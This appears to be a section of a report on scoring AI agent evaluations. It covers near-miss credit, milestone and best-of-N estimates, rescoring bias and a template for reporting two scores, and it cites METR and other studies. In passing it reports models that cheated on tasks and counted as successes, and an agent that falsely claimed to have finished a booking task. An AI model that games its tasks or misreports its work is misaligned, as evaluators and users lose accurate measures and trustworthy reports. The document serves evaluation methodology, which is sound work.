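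METR proposed the 2024 guidelines before it had carried out a full evaluation with them or tested whether the three categories work as expected, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". In its wider guide to such evaluations, METR warns that evaluators overestimate a model if they wrongly call failures spurious and underestimate it if they overlook failures that are easy to fix.

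METR now relies less on correcting individual runs. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR staff first run a new model on a small set of practice tasks and adjust the harness to remove spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate test set. When they find a fault in a task, they can repair it for every model. In January 2026, METR removed 15 tasks from its suite and changed the definitions of 40 others, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring program had errors or the task was easy to cheat on (METR, 2026).

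### Estimating the chance of the last action

Evaluators can estimate how likely the agent was to take the missing action instead of giving full credit for a near miss. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind used two such methods to test for dangerous abilities. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) then examined how well the methods predict actual success.

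The milestone method divides a task into stages that the agent must complete in order. Evaluators start the agent at the beginning of each stage, as if it had completed the earlier ones, and measure how often it completes that stage. They multiply these rates to estimate the agent's chance of completing the whole task.

Suppose an agent reaches the "Request" screen in 60% of runs and, when resumed there, presses the button 2% of the time. The milestone method estimates its success rate as 0.60 × 0.02 = 1.2%. Full credit for near misses would give a score of 60%. A strict score from 20 complete runs would probably be zero, since an agent with a 1.2% success rate succeeds about once in 83 runs. The milestone method can therefore detect a small chance of success that a few complete runs would probably miss, and it also shows that most failures happen at the last action.

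Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten multi-step tasks, mostly with GPT-4o, using 100 complete runs per task and 100 attempts per milestone. When success required passing every milestone in order, the true success rate fell within the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval for nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer mattered, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated success. Agents sometimes reached the right answer after skipping or reordering milestones.

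The other method, expert best-of-N, has the model propose several next actions, which evaluators rank by how probable the model considers them. A human expert picks the first one that seems useful. If it is number i on the list, evaluators multiply the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. If the expert picked "press Request" from third place, the agent's estimated chance of success would be divided by 12, whereas rescoring the run as a success applies no such reduction.

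This penalty is too severe. Even if an agent's first choice is right at every step of a ten-step task, the method estimates its chance of success at 1 in 1,024. In the experiments by Højmark and colleagues, the estimates were too low on every task and had little correlation with actual success. That is a serious flaw in a safety test, because an underestimate can make a dangerous model look harmless.

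Researchers also have to be careful when an agent fails every attempt at every milestone. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what such a result can rule out. In their example, an agent fails ten attempts at each of four milestones. They ask how many more attempts it could make, counting each try at one milestone as an attempt, before we can no longer say with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task is at most 1%.

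The result covers at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps the milestones it has passed. This is because an agent that keeps its progress can retry from the last milestone after failing there, and needs only one success. The risk can therefore depend heavily on whether a missed last action is repairable.

The calculation assumes that the agent's chance of passing each milestone is never higher in real use than in the test. This could easily be false for the hacking agent that asked for permission. Its chance of passing the last milestone may be close to zero in a test where nobody answers and close to one when a user answers.

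### How credit can mislead

If evaluators review only failed runs, their corrections can only raise the score. Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 runs, and a reviewer wrongly overturns 10% of the verdicts they examine. Reviewing only the failures would add five undeserved successes. Reviewing all 100 runs would also remove five deserved successes, so the errors would roughly cancel out.

METR recognised this problem when it excluded the seven faulty tasks in its 2025 evaluation. The evaluation estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. Excluding the tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, but METR called the procedure "highly biased" because it had investigated only failed runs. METR staff also found 14 runs scored as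 successes in which the model had cheated. Marking these as failures had a larger effect in the other direction, lowering the estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

The people choosing which runs to correct may have an interest in the result. METR's 2024 guidelines say that researchers should not use their discretion over spurious failures to lower the total score. This makes sense in tests of dangerous abilities, because a developer may want its model to look weak. On a public leaderboard for office tasks, a developer wants its model to look strong, so researchers should not use their discretion to raise the main score.

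Credit for near misses can also reward an agent that never takes the final action. For example, an agent might handle ten ride requests, enter the right destination in five and the wrong one in the other five, and always stop before pressing the order button. If the evaluator treats the button as pressed only in the five correct cases, the agent gets five successes and orders no wrong rides. An otherwise identical agent that presses the button also gets five successes, but it sends five users to the wrong place. The first agent looks safer only because the evaluator decided which rides to order.

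Evaluators can solve this by pressing the button in all ten cases, preferably in a simulation, and scoring what happens. Both agents then have five successes and five wrong rides. Similarly, in AssistantBench, evaluators should ask for an answer in every run where the agent gave none, including those where it would have been wrong. If developers also train an agent on the lenient score, the agent may learn that the last action is optional.

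Finally, rescoring can hide a false report. In the hotel example, the agent claimed it had added the request when it hadn't. Adding the missing preference would make that claim true, and the rescored run would look faultless. Evaluators should therefore compare the agent's statements with the state it left before they add anything that was missing.

### A template for reporting both scores

Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by choosing a rule on practice tasks and publishing it before they see the test results. For an agent that changes records in apps, it could read:

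A run passes on the main score only if the agent made every required change and closed the run. For the second score, we apply two corrections to every run, whether it passed or failed. If a run has no closing act, we add one that makes no claim about the result. If a run ends on a screen where one press would apply the agent's choices, we restore that screen, press the button and score the result, even if the choices are wrong. We check the agent's claims against the state the agent left, before these corrections.

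We can apply this rule to the invented agent. Of its 100 runs, 50 succeeded, 12 lacked only the closing act, 8 lacked only the last change and 30 failed earlier. Suppose that in 5 of those earlier failures the agent filled in a form incorrectly and stopped at the final button, and that it falsely claimed to have finished in 10 of the 13 runs that ended at such a button.

| Terminal action supplied | Strict score | Score with it supplied | Runs corrected | Runs changed to success | False claims in corrected runs |
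|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing act | 50% | 62% | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Last change | 50% | 58% | 13 | 8 | 10 |
| Both | 50% | 70% | 25 | 20 | 10 |

A company that wants an agent to handle bookings alone should use the 50% score and worry about the 10 false claims. The 70% score is more relevant if a person will check each form and press the final button, and the harness closes the run. But the form was wrong in 5 of the 13 runs that stopped at the button, and that person would have to notice the errors.

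In a test of dangerous abilities, the 70% should be the main figure unless further runs show that the agent doesn't take the last action even after simple fixes. The size of the correction is uncertain with only 100 runs. The 8 runs that lacked only the last change are consistent with a true rate of about 4% to 15%.

METR reported its results in a similar way when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, although the disputed runs involved cheating. METR (2026) estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those runs were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, and gave a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. A reader who saw only one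 of them would not have known how much it depended on the scoring rule.
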